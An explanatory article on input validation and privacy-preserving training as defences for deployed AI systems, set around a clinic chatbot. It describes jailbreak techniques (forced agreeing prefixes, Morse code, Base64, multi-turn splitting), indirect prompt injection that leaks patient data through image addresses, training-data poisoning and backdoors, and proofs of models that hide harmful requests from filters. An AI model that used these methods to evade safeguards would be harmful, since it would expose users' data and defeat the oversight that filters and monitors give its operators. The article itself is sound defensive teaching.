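# Input validation and privacy-preserving machine learning as defences for deployed AI systems

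## What the two defences are and which attacks they answer

Input validation means checking, cleaning or rejecting inputs before a model acts on them. Examples include a cap on message length and a second model that decides whether the main model should receive each message. Privacy-preserving machine learning limits what a model, or the service that runs it, can reveal about its training data or the data its users send. It includes training methods that obscure any one person's contribution and processors designed to keep a cloud company from reading its customers' questions.

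Both ideas are older than today's chatbots. Web developers have long checked what visitors type into forms, because unchecked text that reaches a database may run as a command. Differential privacy, the best-known formal notion of privacy, grew out of work on published statistics, after Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had shown that an attacker could recover individual records from aggregate figures. Machine learning makes both problems harder. A programmer can send commands and data to a database separately, but a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text to predict and generate text, receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents as one stream, with no strict grammar to distinguish instructions from quoted text. Its parameters also hold traces of the training text, in a form that nobody can search record by record.

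Most of the vocabulary comes from two public catalogues. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: disrupting a system, making it misbehave, extracting private information or, with generative AI, getting round limits on its use. The other catalogue comes from OWASP, a community that publishes open guidance on software security. OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* describes an AI product as ordinary software built round data, models, prompts, retrieval sources and tools, and attackers can target each of those parts.

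### The path of one request

Suppose a clinic gives its patients a chat assistant. A patient asks it what a blood result means and whether a doctor can see her this week, perhaps attaching a photograph of the result. Anyone who can open an account can send it messages and photographs too, so an attacker may simply be a user. Such an attacker has the ability to send inputs and read the answers, which Vassilev and colleagues call query access, and many attacks need nothing more.

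The clinic's application then combines the message with a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. In a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, it also looks up material that may help with the answer, such as the patient's record, the clinic's opening hours or a web page about blood tests. Anyone who can edit one of these sources can use it to attack the system, and attackers may also try to steal the stored documents. Applications usually keep documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. OWASP AI Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* cites attacks that turn embeddings back into text, recovering 50 to 70 per cent of the words in some tests and exactly reconstructing 92 per cent of short inputs in another. A clinic whose embeddings are stolen should therefore assume that the documents have been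 stolen too.

An input filter comes next. It accepts or rejects an input using fixed rules or a trained model. A filter that reads only the patient's message will miss an instruction in a retrieved web page, so OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends checking outside data as early as possible, where it enters. A filter run by another company also exposes the prompt to that company.

The accepted text goes to the model, often on a supplier's computers. Encryption protects the text on the way, but in ordinary serving the machine has to decrypt it before computing on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. The model writes an answer or calls a tool, such as the clinic's booking system or e-mail, so harmful text can lead to a harmful action. Tool results also enter the model's next prompt as new input, which a filter that checks only the user's original text will miss.

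Logs of the exchange may hold times, user names, prompts, outputs and tool calls. Operators need these logs to reconstruct an attack, but the logs also create another copy of what the patient wrote. For retrieved passages, OWASP AI Exchange recommends logging identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text) instead of the passages. Months later, the clinic or its supplier may retrain the model on logged conversations. The training data would then include the words of the patient and of anyone who tried to corrupt the model. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, less than 24 hours after launch.

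Which defences an organisation can install depends on which parts of the system it runs. A clinic that uses a hosted model controls its application, prompts, retrieved data and tool permissions, while the supplier operates the model and its servers. A clinic that runs a downloaded model is also responsible for hosting it, and one that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data. OWASP AI Exchange notes that real products often combine all three arrangements. The company that builds the application can do most input validation itself. Private training has to be done by whoever trains the model, so a company that builds on someone else's model can only ask for evidence of it.

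### Attacks on behaviour

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misjudges it. An attacker who holds a copy of the model can compute the change. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its error; the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the error. The fast gradient sign method of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues adds to an image x, whose correct label is l, the perturbation

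p = α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

Here J is the model's error, θ is its parameters and α is a small number that caps the change to each pixel. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to move each pixel to increase the error. The sign function keeps only each pixel's direction, so all the pixels move by the same tiny amount.

An attacker without a copy can probe the live model and infer from its answers how to change the input. The two catalogues disagree about how many queries this takes. Vassilev and colleagues estimate typically fewer than 1,000 for recent methods, while OWASP AI Exchange puts the number in the thousands. The difference matters to an operator who relies on a rate limit to hold attackers off, because at one query a minute, 10,000 queries take about a week and 1,000 take 17 hours. An attacker who prepares the input on a similar model, hoping that it will also fool the target, doesn't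 need to query the target. Researchers have also used physical changes, fooling road-sign classifiers with stickers and face recognition with printed spectacle frames.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its maker forbade. Some jailbreaks exploit conflicts within the model's training. For instance, if a user tells the model to begin its reply with words of agreement, its training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Others use formats that the model may be able to read but that its safety training did not cover, such as Morse code, a rare language or Base64 (an encoding of data as plain characters). Attackers can also spread a request over many turns, and a filter that judges each message separately may not flag any of them.

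In its wider sense, prompt injection includes what both catalogues call direct injection, where the user writes the manipulative instructions, and indirect injection, where a third party hides them in material that the model reads. A direct injection that defeats the maker's restrictions is a jailbreak; others target the system prompt or the application's tools. The term is clearest in its narrower sense, which covers only indirect injection, where a third party turns the model against its own user. For example, a job applicant might write in white letters on a white page that the recruiter's model should invite them to an interview. In a clinic, a doctored page about blood tests might instruct the assistant to put the patient's results into a web address that belongs to the attacker, who receives them when the patient's browser fetches an image from that address. No method of private training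 would prevent this loss of privacy, because it comes from an attack on the model's behaviour.

An attacker can also act earlier by poisoning the training data, adding or altering examples so that the finished model performs badly in general, errs on chosen inputs or contains a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger; in a chatbot, a trigger phrase can act as a jailbreak for any request. Poisoning is possible because developers collect text from sources that no single party controls. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains behind them and replace the content. A document planted in a retrieval store has a similar effect on answers, but it acts immediately and does not change the model's parameters, so removing it ends the attack unless copies have spread.

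### Attacks on confidentiality

Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data. That can be harmful by itself: if a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, membership amounts to a diagnosis. The simplest method relies on the fact that training lowers a model's error on its training examples. Write ℓ(θ, z) for the error of a model with parameters θ on a record z. The attacker guesses that z was a training example if

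ℓ(θ, z) < τ

where the threshold τ is the average error on training examples. Stronger versions train further "shadow" models on similar data, measure how confident such models are about records inside and outside their training sets, and test which pattern the target's answer fits.

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular passages of its training data, and an extraction attack recovers those passages. The attacker prompts the model with many openings, collects the continuations and uses membership inference to separate real training text from text the model made up. An input filter can do little against this attack because the opening words of a letter or news article are an ordinary prompt.

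Reconstruction attacks rebuild records from published statistics or model parameters computed on them. The results depend heavily on what information the attacker already has. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Borja Balle and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew every training record except the one to recover. A related method, model inversion, produces a typical member of a class, such as a face of the right general kind, but does not recover an actual record.

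An intruder or an employee of the supplier can read prompts on the server without using machine learning. Some suppliers log inputs for security monitoring unless the customer opts out, and a court may order a supplier to hand over whatever it has stored. When a model passes a document on to other services, the document can be read at each of those too.

### The defences and what they leave open

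Input validation takes several forms. Format and range checks apply fixed rules, such as a maximum length, a set of permitted characters or a plausible range for a blood count. Anomaly detection flags inputs that differ too much from the training data or from normal traffic. A learned filter is a model that classifies inputs as attacks or as harmless. Input transformation alters an input to remove its harmful part, for example by smoothing an image, paraphrasing a message or deleting invisible characters, and then passes it on.

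Different forms of input validation often depend on one another. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks identical to the Latin "a", and standard Unicode normalisation leaves it unchanged, so a filter that searches for forbidden words will miss one spelled with the Cyrillic letter unless an earlier step maps look-alike letters to a common form.

On the privacy side, differential privacy (DP) mathematically limits how much one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. Smaller values of its two parameters, ε and δ, mean a stronger limit. Federated learning keeps data on users' devices or sites and sends only model updates to a central server. Encrypted computation lets a server work on data it cannot read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. The hardware signs a certificate, called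 an attestation, that identifies the code running inside. Suppliers may also offer zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request.

| Attack | Technique meant to stop it | What that technique leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Anomaly detection; input transformation | Inputs crafted to look normal; anything the model has memorised |
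| Jailbreak | Learned filter on the user's message | Instructions in retrieved material; extraction through ordinary prompts |
| Prompt injection | Filter on outside material; markers that separate it from instructions | Jailbreaks by the user; an operator who reads the prompt |
| Poisoned training data | Checks on the training set before training | Attacks on a cleanly trained model, such as jailbreaks and adversarial examples |
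| Membership inference | DP training | Inference about groups in the data; theft of the model; prompts on the server |
| Extraction of memorised text | DP training | Leaks of text in the prompt, including retrieved documents |
| Reconstruction of records | DP training or DP statistics | Records that an intruder copies straight from storage |
| Reading prompts on the server | TEE or encrypted computation; zero data retention for stored copies | Jailbreaks and prompt injections; whatever the model reveals in its answers |

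Federated learning fits none of these rows exactly. It addresses the risk that someone steals or misuses a central store of training data, but it also creates a new route for poisoning, since a corrupt participant can send a corrupt update. Vassilev and colleagues stress that even if data stays secret during training, people who query the finished model may still extract what it learned. Output checks can prevent part of this leakage by comparing the model's answers with an index of the training text and blocking long matches, though paraphrases and short passages will get through.

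### Three kinds of evidence

A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented. For example, the definition of DP limits how well any membership inference attack against a single record can succeed. The guarantee does not hold outside those assumptions, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs found in cryptography.

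A controlled experiment measures a defence against attacks that the experimenters choose. Experimenters usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of targeted tasks) in which the attacker gets the intended result, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly rejects. The results depend heavily on whether the attacks are static, meaning a fixed list of known attacks, or adaptive, meaning that the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get past it. Florian Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to circumvent 13 published defences against adversarial examples. A single successful attack is enough to disprove a claim of security, but testers may fail to find one only because they gave up too soon. In privacy research, experimenters plant unique fake items called canaries, whose reappearance reveals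 a leak. This test sets a lower limit on how much a model leaks, which researchers can compare with the upper limit from a proof.

Observing a live service shows what real attackers do and how often. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the researchers found none of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Because the sample included only uncertain cases, it missed any page that fooled the detector outright. Privacy attacks are harder to observe, because a membership inference attack can look like ordinary queries in a log.

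## Proofs about input validation

The simplest input checks have the strongest guarantees. Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a model that takes four numbers: the applicant's age, monthly income, existing debt and years at the current address. Before the model runs, a few lines of code reject any application whose age is not a whole number from 18 to 100 or whose income is outside 0 to 50,000, with similar limits on the other two inputs. A programmer can prove that this code enforces the limits against every attacker, so no application with an age of minus five or text in the income field will reach the model. An age field that accepts only 83 values also cannot contain a database command or an instruction to a language model.

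The code does not establish that the numbers are true. An applicant who earns 2,100 a month and enters 3,400 passes every check, because many honest applicants earn 3,400. Someone who can submit many applications may learn which small lies help most by changing one field at a time and watching the decision, and can keep every application in range while doing so. A tighter income limit would also shut out honest applicants. Rules that compare fields, such as one that rejects more years at an address than years of life, catch only careless lies. To catch careful ones, the lender has to check a source outside the form, such as a payslip or a credit record.

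### What rules about form can enforce

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) worked out when a guard can enforce a policy exactly. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden strings, and an exact guard is a program that blocks every forbidden string and passes all others. If any string can be an input, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program always finishes and correctly answers whether a string is forbidden.

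One half of the proof is immediate, since an exact guard is itself a program that decides the policy. The other result is that every guard for an undecidable policy errs on infinitely many strings. If a guard erred on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and obtain a perfect decision procedure, which cannot exist. Amer and colleagues wrote about the outputs of language models, but the argument depends only on the fact that any string can appear, so it also applies to a text box without a length limit.

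Whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list is decidable, and a simple program can check it in one pass. No program can decide for every piece of code whether running it would ever delete a file, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. That problem asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved it undecidable. A policy that forbids exactly the false sentences of arithmetic is also undecidable.

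The theorem does not rule out an exact guard when there is a length limit. The set of forbidden strings is then finite, so an enormous look-up table could in principle identify them all, although no general procedure can build the table from the limit. The theorem also does not show that errors are common. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of ordinary traffic, some guard blocks everything forbidden while wrongly blocking as small a share of the traffic as one likes. Attackers, however, do not follow the pattern of ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets past the guard half the time and does 10,000 dollars of damage each time, the expected loss is at least 5 dollars a request, however accurate the guard is on everyone else.

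### Detecting adversarial examples

Proofs about adversarial images can be more precise because the attacker may change an image only by up to a set distance. In this setting, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance r on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance r, either gives the right label or rejects. Many researchers turned to detection because rejecting a suspicious image seemed much easier than classifying it correctly.

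Florian Tramèr proved that the gain is at most a factor of two in distance. As Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed, anyone who has a detector robust at distance r can build from it a classifier that never rejects and is robust at r/2. The classifier works as follows on an image z that an attacker may have altered:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts, return its label.
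2. If it rejects, search all images within r/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the attacker moved an original image x by at most r/2 to reach z. The detector accepts x, and x lies within r/2 of z, so the search will find at least one image. Any image it finds lies within r/2 of z, and hence within r/2 + r/2 = r of x. The detector never accepts a misclassified image within r of x, so the classifier returns the correct label.

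Engineers use the same reasoning in error-correcting codes. If valid messages differ enough that a receiver can always detect up to d errors, then a message with fewer than d/2 errors is still closer to the original than to any other valid message, and the receiver can correct it by choosing the nearest valid one. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at r/2 yields a detector robust at r, although that detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust.

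The classifier can't be run in practice because searching every image near z is infeasible for a large neural network. Tramèr used it to test whether published claims were plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence he cites suggests that a lack of data limits the robustness of classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. So a detector that implies a classifier far better than any known should arouse suspicion.

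He examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best of the time. The results for one detector for small colour photographs, by David Miller and colleagues, amounted to at least 75 per cent accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 (the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels). That implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, half that size, where the best real classifier managed 30 per cent. Most of the 12 detectors had been tested only against static attacks, and success there was treated as success against all attacks. Another detector's test on handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance from one digit's image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

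The reduction does not prove any of the 12 claims false, since one of them might reflect an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. Stronger attacks later refuted several of them. The proof also requires a measure of distance under which going through z is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of an adversarial sticker, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not apply to stickers.

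Tramèr also found the factor of two among defences with mathematical guarantees. The best such classifier he considered had a proven accuracy of 39 per cent on small colour photographs when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255. Another group's detector had a proven accuracy of 37 per cent when the attacker could change each value by up to 8 levels.

### Randomised smoothing

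Randomised smoothing is the main method for giving large image classifiers guarantees of this kind. It turns any classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same within a certain distance of the input. The idea came from differential privacy through a defence called PixelDP, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the tight version of the guarantee.

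Start with an ordinary classifier f and an image x. Make many copies of x, add independent random noise to every pixel of each copy, classify all the copies with f and return the class that comes up most often. The smoothed classifier g is therefore

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where N(0, σ²I) is bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class, or a lower bound on it, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, or an upper bound. Then g returns the same class for every image within distance

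R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to that radius can change 100 values by about 16 levels out of 255 each, or all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by less than half a level each.

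The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, of all those that give class A to 90 per cent of the original cloud, would lose the most when the cloud moves. The answer is one that splits the space along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. Even for this worst case, a shift of length d leaves class A with probability

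Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75. A shift of 0.64 reduces it to one half, where the majority can change. The proof requires no assumptions about how f works, so it covers networks of any size. The bound is also the best possible given only p_A and p_B, because for any larger shift, some classifier with the same values would change its answer.

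The guarantee has several limitations. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from samples. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per image, and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. A prediction without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force abstentions within the certified radius by choosing a change that nearly ties the vote.

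More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it also obscures the picture, which lowers p_A. In the 2019 experiments, 49 per cent of ImageNet test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5, and 12 per cent at radius 3. Researchers now often put a denoiser in front of the classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on the finding that diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, remove the noise very well without special training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts certification time nearly tenfold by calculating the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so smoothing may certify a mistake, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit.

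Text has no obvious counterpart to this radius. Two images a small distance apart look alike to a person, so a guarantee of the same answer for both is useful. In text, adding one "not" can reverse the meaning, while a paraphrase may keep the meaning and share almost no words with the original. An engineer could add noise to the text's embedding instead, but a learned model produces that embedding, so its mistakes about which texts are similar would carry over to the certificate. An attacker can also write a jailbreak from scratch, which leaves no harmless original to measure a distance from.

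Researchers have proved guarantees for text by counting changes to the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for prompts that differ from a given one in up to a certain number of units, wherever the changes fall in the part of the prompt open to attack. This suits attacks that insert a few odd strings tuned against the model by an optimiser, but it gives no protection against a paraphrase of the whole request. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt, has a certificate that assumes an attack stops working once a set number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that such changes usually break the attack. Tuned strings tend to be fragile in this way, but a jailbreak in ordinary prose may not be, because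 it still makes sense with a few typing errors.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Learned prompt filters try to judge meaning directly, usually with a model much smaller than the one they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such filter can work, however well it is trained.

Their theorem starts with a source of innocent prompts, such as the ordinary users of a chatbot, varied enough that a great many different prompts are plausible. The filter's makers may query the protected model as often as they like during training, but they cannot look inside it, and the filter has to let nearly all innocent prompts through. Under these conditions there exist an attacker and a model with the following properties:

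- The attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful output.
- On almost all innocent prompts the model behaves exactly like an ordinary one.
- A filter that runs much faster than the model can do hardly better than guess which prompts are the attacker's.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a fixed amount of computing. The sender can prepare a puzzle quickly, and extra processors do not help anyone else open it faster. The attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle, in a prompt that looks innocent, and the model has time to open it but the filter does not. The theorem therefore assumes that these puzzles are secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

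The assumption about speed matches practice, since a filter that used as much computation as the model would double the computation needed for each request. However, Ball and colleagues designed the model, which they call contrived, to look for concealed puzzles and follow the instructions inside. So the theorem shows that no method of building fast filters works for every possible model, but not that a given commercial model can't be protected. That would require evidence that the model can decode requests that its filter cannot. Jailbreaks in Morse code or a rare language may exploit such a gap, though a better filter can decode Morse code, whereas no fast filter can solve a time-lock puzzle.

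The main theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would also need to be aligned, and that an operator who trusted it could use it in place of the model. This argument is weaker than a proof, because training a filter to decide reliably whether to pass a prompt may be easier than training a model to behave well on every task.

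Two further theorems cover stronger filters, including any that run in polynomial time, the usual standard of feasible computing. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with them or by holding the private half of a published key. Ball and colleagues admit that this may sound far-fetched for today's systems. However, it resembles a backdoor, and a company that downloads a model from a stranger cannot rule out a planted key by querying the model.

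Changing prompts instead of rejecting them does not remove the difficulty. Ball and colleagues consider watermarks (hidden statistical marks in generated text) that survive certain edits, such as swapping a few words. If such a watermark exists, an attacker can hide a harmful request in the same way, and an input transformation that makes only those edits will leave the request intact.

Their companion theorem concerns output filters, which read the prompt and the answer before the user sees the answer. For every model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them apart from the original's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The proof constructs that standard, which can depend on a message that nobody can extract from the answer in a reasonable time. The theorem does not apply where a reader can easily recognise harm,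 as in an answer that contains a recipe for a bomb. Ball and colleagues say that building an output filter is trivial in such cases. They are concerned with less obvious harm, such as a long business plan to cut costs that quietly shuts out certain clients.

These theorems support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee the safety of an arbitrary model with filters alone and no knowledge of its inner workings. Ball and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

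### Theorems on prompt injection

In 2026 several groups proved limits aimed at prompt injection. Their assumptions differ, and so does the force of what they prove.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) studied input transformations that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They assigned every prompt a danger score and called a prompt safe if its score was below a threshold. They proved that no rewriting rule can do all three of the following: leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar rewrites to similar prompts (in mathematical terms, be continuous), and make every prompt safe. They checked the proofs by computer in the proof assistant Lean.

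To see why, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and only those below 0.5 are safe. The rule has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves 0.5 unchanged, which is not safe. The basic theorem is fairly weak, because the prompt that gets through is exactly on the border. If the danger score also rises steeply enough near the border, a whole region of dangerous prompts stays dangerous after rewriting.

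Real prompts are discrete strings of characters, so Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets. In that version, a rule that makes every prompt safe must give some different prompts the same rewrite. A defender may want this, since the rule is meant to turn attacks into harmless prompts. The theorem does not cover filters that reject prompts outright, because they are not continuous. It also does not cover changes in how developers train the model.

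A language model converts trusted instructions and untrusted documents into the same kind of internal representation. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) proved in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that if the two sets of representations overlap at all, no method of reading them can always tell where a text came from. When trusted and untrusted texts are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without any overlap. A TV of 0.98 therefore means an error rate of at least 1 per cent.

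So the error may be tiny on average, but an attacker will look for text in the overlap. The proof also assumes that nothing outside the model keeps the two sources apart. An application that fetches a web page can treat the page as untrusted, and either filter it before it enters the prompt or withhold certain tools while the model works on it. Even then, the source of a text does not settle whether to act on it.

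The loan application has the same difficulty, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) turned into a theorem in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. In their example, the sender of an e-mail asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The refund is proper if the approval is real and improper if the sender invented it, but the text can be the same in both cases and need not contain a suspicious command. In their experiments, two of Meta's injection filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, were given only the e-mail and distinguished false claims of authority from neutral requests about as well as chance.

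If the assistant has exactly the same information in the honest case and in the attack, it must act with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. An assistant that always refuses external requests avoids the attack but also refuses every honest colleague. Training cannot change the sum, because the assistant lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

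The theorem does not apply if the assistant can tell the two cases apart, for example by looking the approval up in the finance system or asking the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this limit clearly, but their title goes further than their proof, which leaves open whether such indistinguishable pairs exist in a given deployment. They argue that these pairs will become common as assistants take on broader work, because attackers can invent endless circumstances and each means of verification covers only some of them. The operator of a narrow assistant may be able to close every gap in verification. For example, an assistant that can only pay refunds recorded as approved does not need to judge the e-mail's story.

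That arrangement moves the check from the input to the action, where exact guarantees are again possible. Amer and colleagues proved that a monitor which observes every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can exactly enforce any policy that names the forbidden actions. In the clinic, a monitor could stop the assistant from sending e-mail to any address outside the staff directory, whatever instructions a doctored web page contained. The guarantee does not cover harms that depend on content. If the assistant sends a colleague a false blood result, the address is permitted, and detecting the harm again requires interpreting the text.

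## Proofs about private training

The guarantees for input validation no longer hold when a check has to interpret meaning. Differential privacy avoids this problem because nobody has to decide which facts in a record are sensitive. It limits the influence of each whole record, whatever the record contains, by adding randomness to the computation.

An old survey technique shows the idea in its simplest form. Suppose a clinic wants to know what share p of its patients have taken an illegal drug. Each patient tosses a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A patient who has taken the drug says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who has not says it with probability 1/4, so a "yes" does not prove that she took it. The clinic can still estimate p, because it expects a share of 1/4 + p/2 to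 answer "yes". If 40 per cent do, p is about 30 per cent.

### The definition

In the survey, a "yes" is three times as likely from a patient who took the drug as from one who did not. Differential privacy generalises that ratio to any computation. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, with ε alone, and a second paper in the same year added δ. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

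P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. In machine learning, M is the whole training procedure and its output is the finished model. One record can therefore raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. The limit also applies in the other direction, because either dataset can be D. In the survey, e^ε = 3, so ε is about 1.1, and δ = 0. The factor e^ε grows exponentially with ε, from 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

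A guarantee with δ = 0 is called pure. A positive δ allows rare outcomes that break the limit, and it must be tiny. If neighbouring datasets differ by one replaced record, a clinic that picks one of its 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's entire file satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. Trainers therefore choose a δ below one divided by the number of records.

A deterministic algorithm can meet the definition only if its output does not depend on its data. Otherwise, there are two neighbouring datasets that give different outputs, and an attacker who knows that the real dataset is one of them can tell from the output which one it is. The guarantee is a property of the procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting one finished model.

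The definition does not specify what counts as a record. This choice is called the unit of privacy, and for a language model it may be a text sequence of fixed length, a document, or everything one person contributed. The meaning of "neighbouring" varies too. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) explains that some researchers add or remove a record, others replace one with another, and others set one to a default value. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a pure guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record becomes 2ε for replacing one. Two developers who both report ε = 2 may therefore offer quite different protection.

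### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training moves the parameters a little against the gradient of the error, many thousands of times, using a batch of examples each time. A developer could train a model this way and add noise to the finished parameters. The difficulty is that nobody has a useful estimate of how far one example can change the parameters of a neural network, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, instead limited each example's influence at every step. Their version of DP-SGD works as follows:

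1. Form a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient g of the error separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
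5. Divide by the expected batch size, qN, and move the parameters a small way in the opposite direction.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

In a model with two parameters, trained on a batch of two patients with C = 1, the first patient's gradient might be (3, 4). Its length is 5, so clipping divides it by 5 and leaves (0.6, 0.8). If the second patient's gradient is (0.3, −0.4), its length is 0.5 and it stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). With σ = 1, the noise might be (−0.5, 0.8), which gives (0.4, 1.2), or (0.2, 0.6) after division by two. Clipping would also reduce a gradient of length 500, which a patient with a very unusual record might have, to length 1.

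Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but they usually clip the batch's average gradient. That does not protect individuals, because a single huge gradient can determine the direction of the average.

Clipping ensures that removing one patient shifts the gradient sum by at most C, and the added noise has standard deviation σC. To tell whether the patient was included, an attacker who sees the noisy sum has to decide which of two overlapping bell curves it came from. Randomised smoothing relies on the same kind of overlap.

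The noise reduces accuracy. In a network with a million parameters, noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate has a total length of about 1,000. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients with C = 1 is at most 1,000 long, even if they all point the same way. Training still works because the random noise partly cancels over many steps, while the useful part of the gradients accumulates. Larger batches help because the same noise is spread over more examples.

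### Adding up the cost

Random batches reduce the privacy loss from each step, since most steps do not use a given record. If a step has ε = 1 for the examples in its batch and each example has a 1 per cent chance of being in the batch, the step's ε for any one record is only about 0.017.

These costs accumulate over the training run. By the basic composition theorem, k steps that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. This is a worst case in which every step reveals as much as it possibly can. An advanced theorem accepts a slightly larger δ, by an amount δ′, in return for a total of

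kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

For 100 steps, each with ε = 0.1, and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, simple addition gives a total ε of 10 and the advanced theorem gives about 5.9. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) found the exact worst case and constructed computations that reach it. Proving a smaller total therefore requires more information about the steps than their ε and δ.

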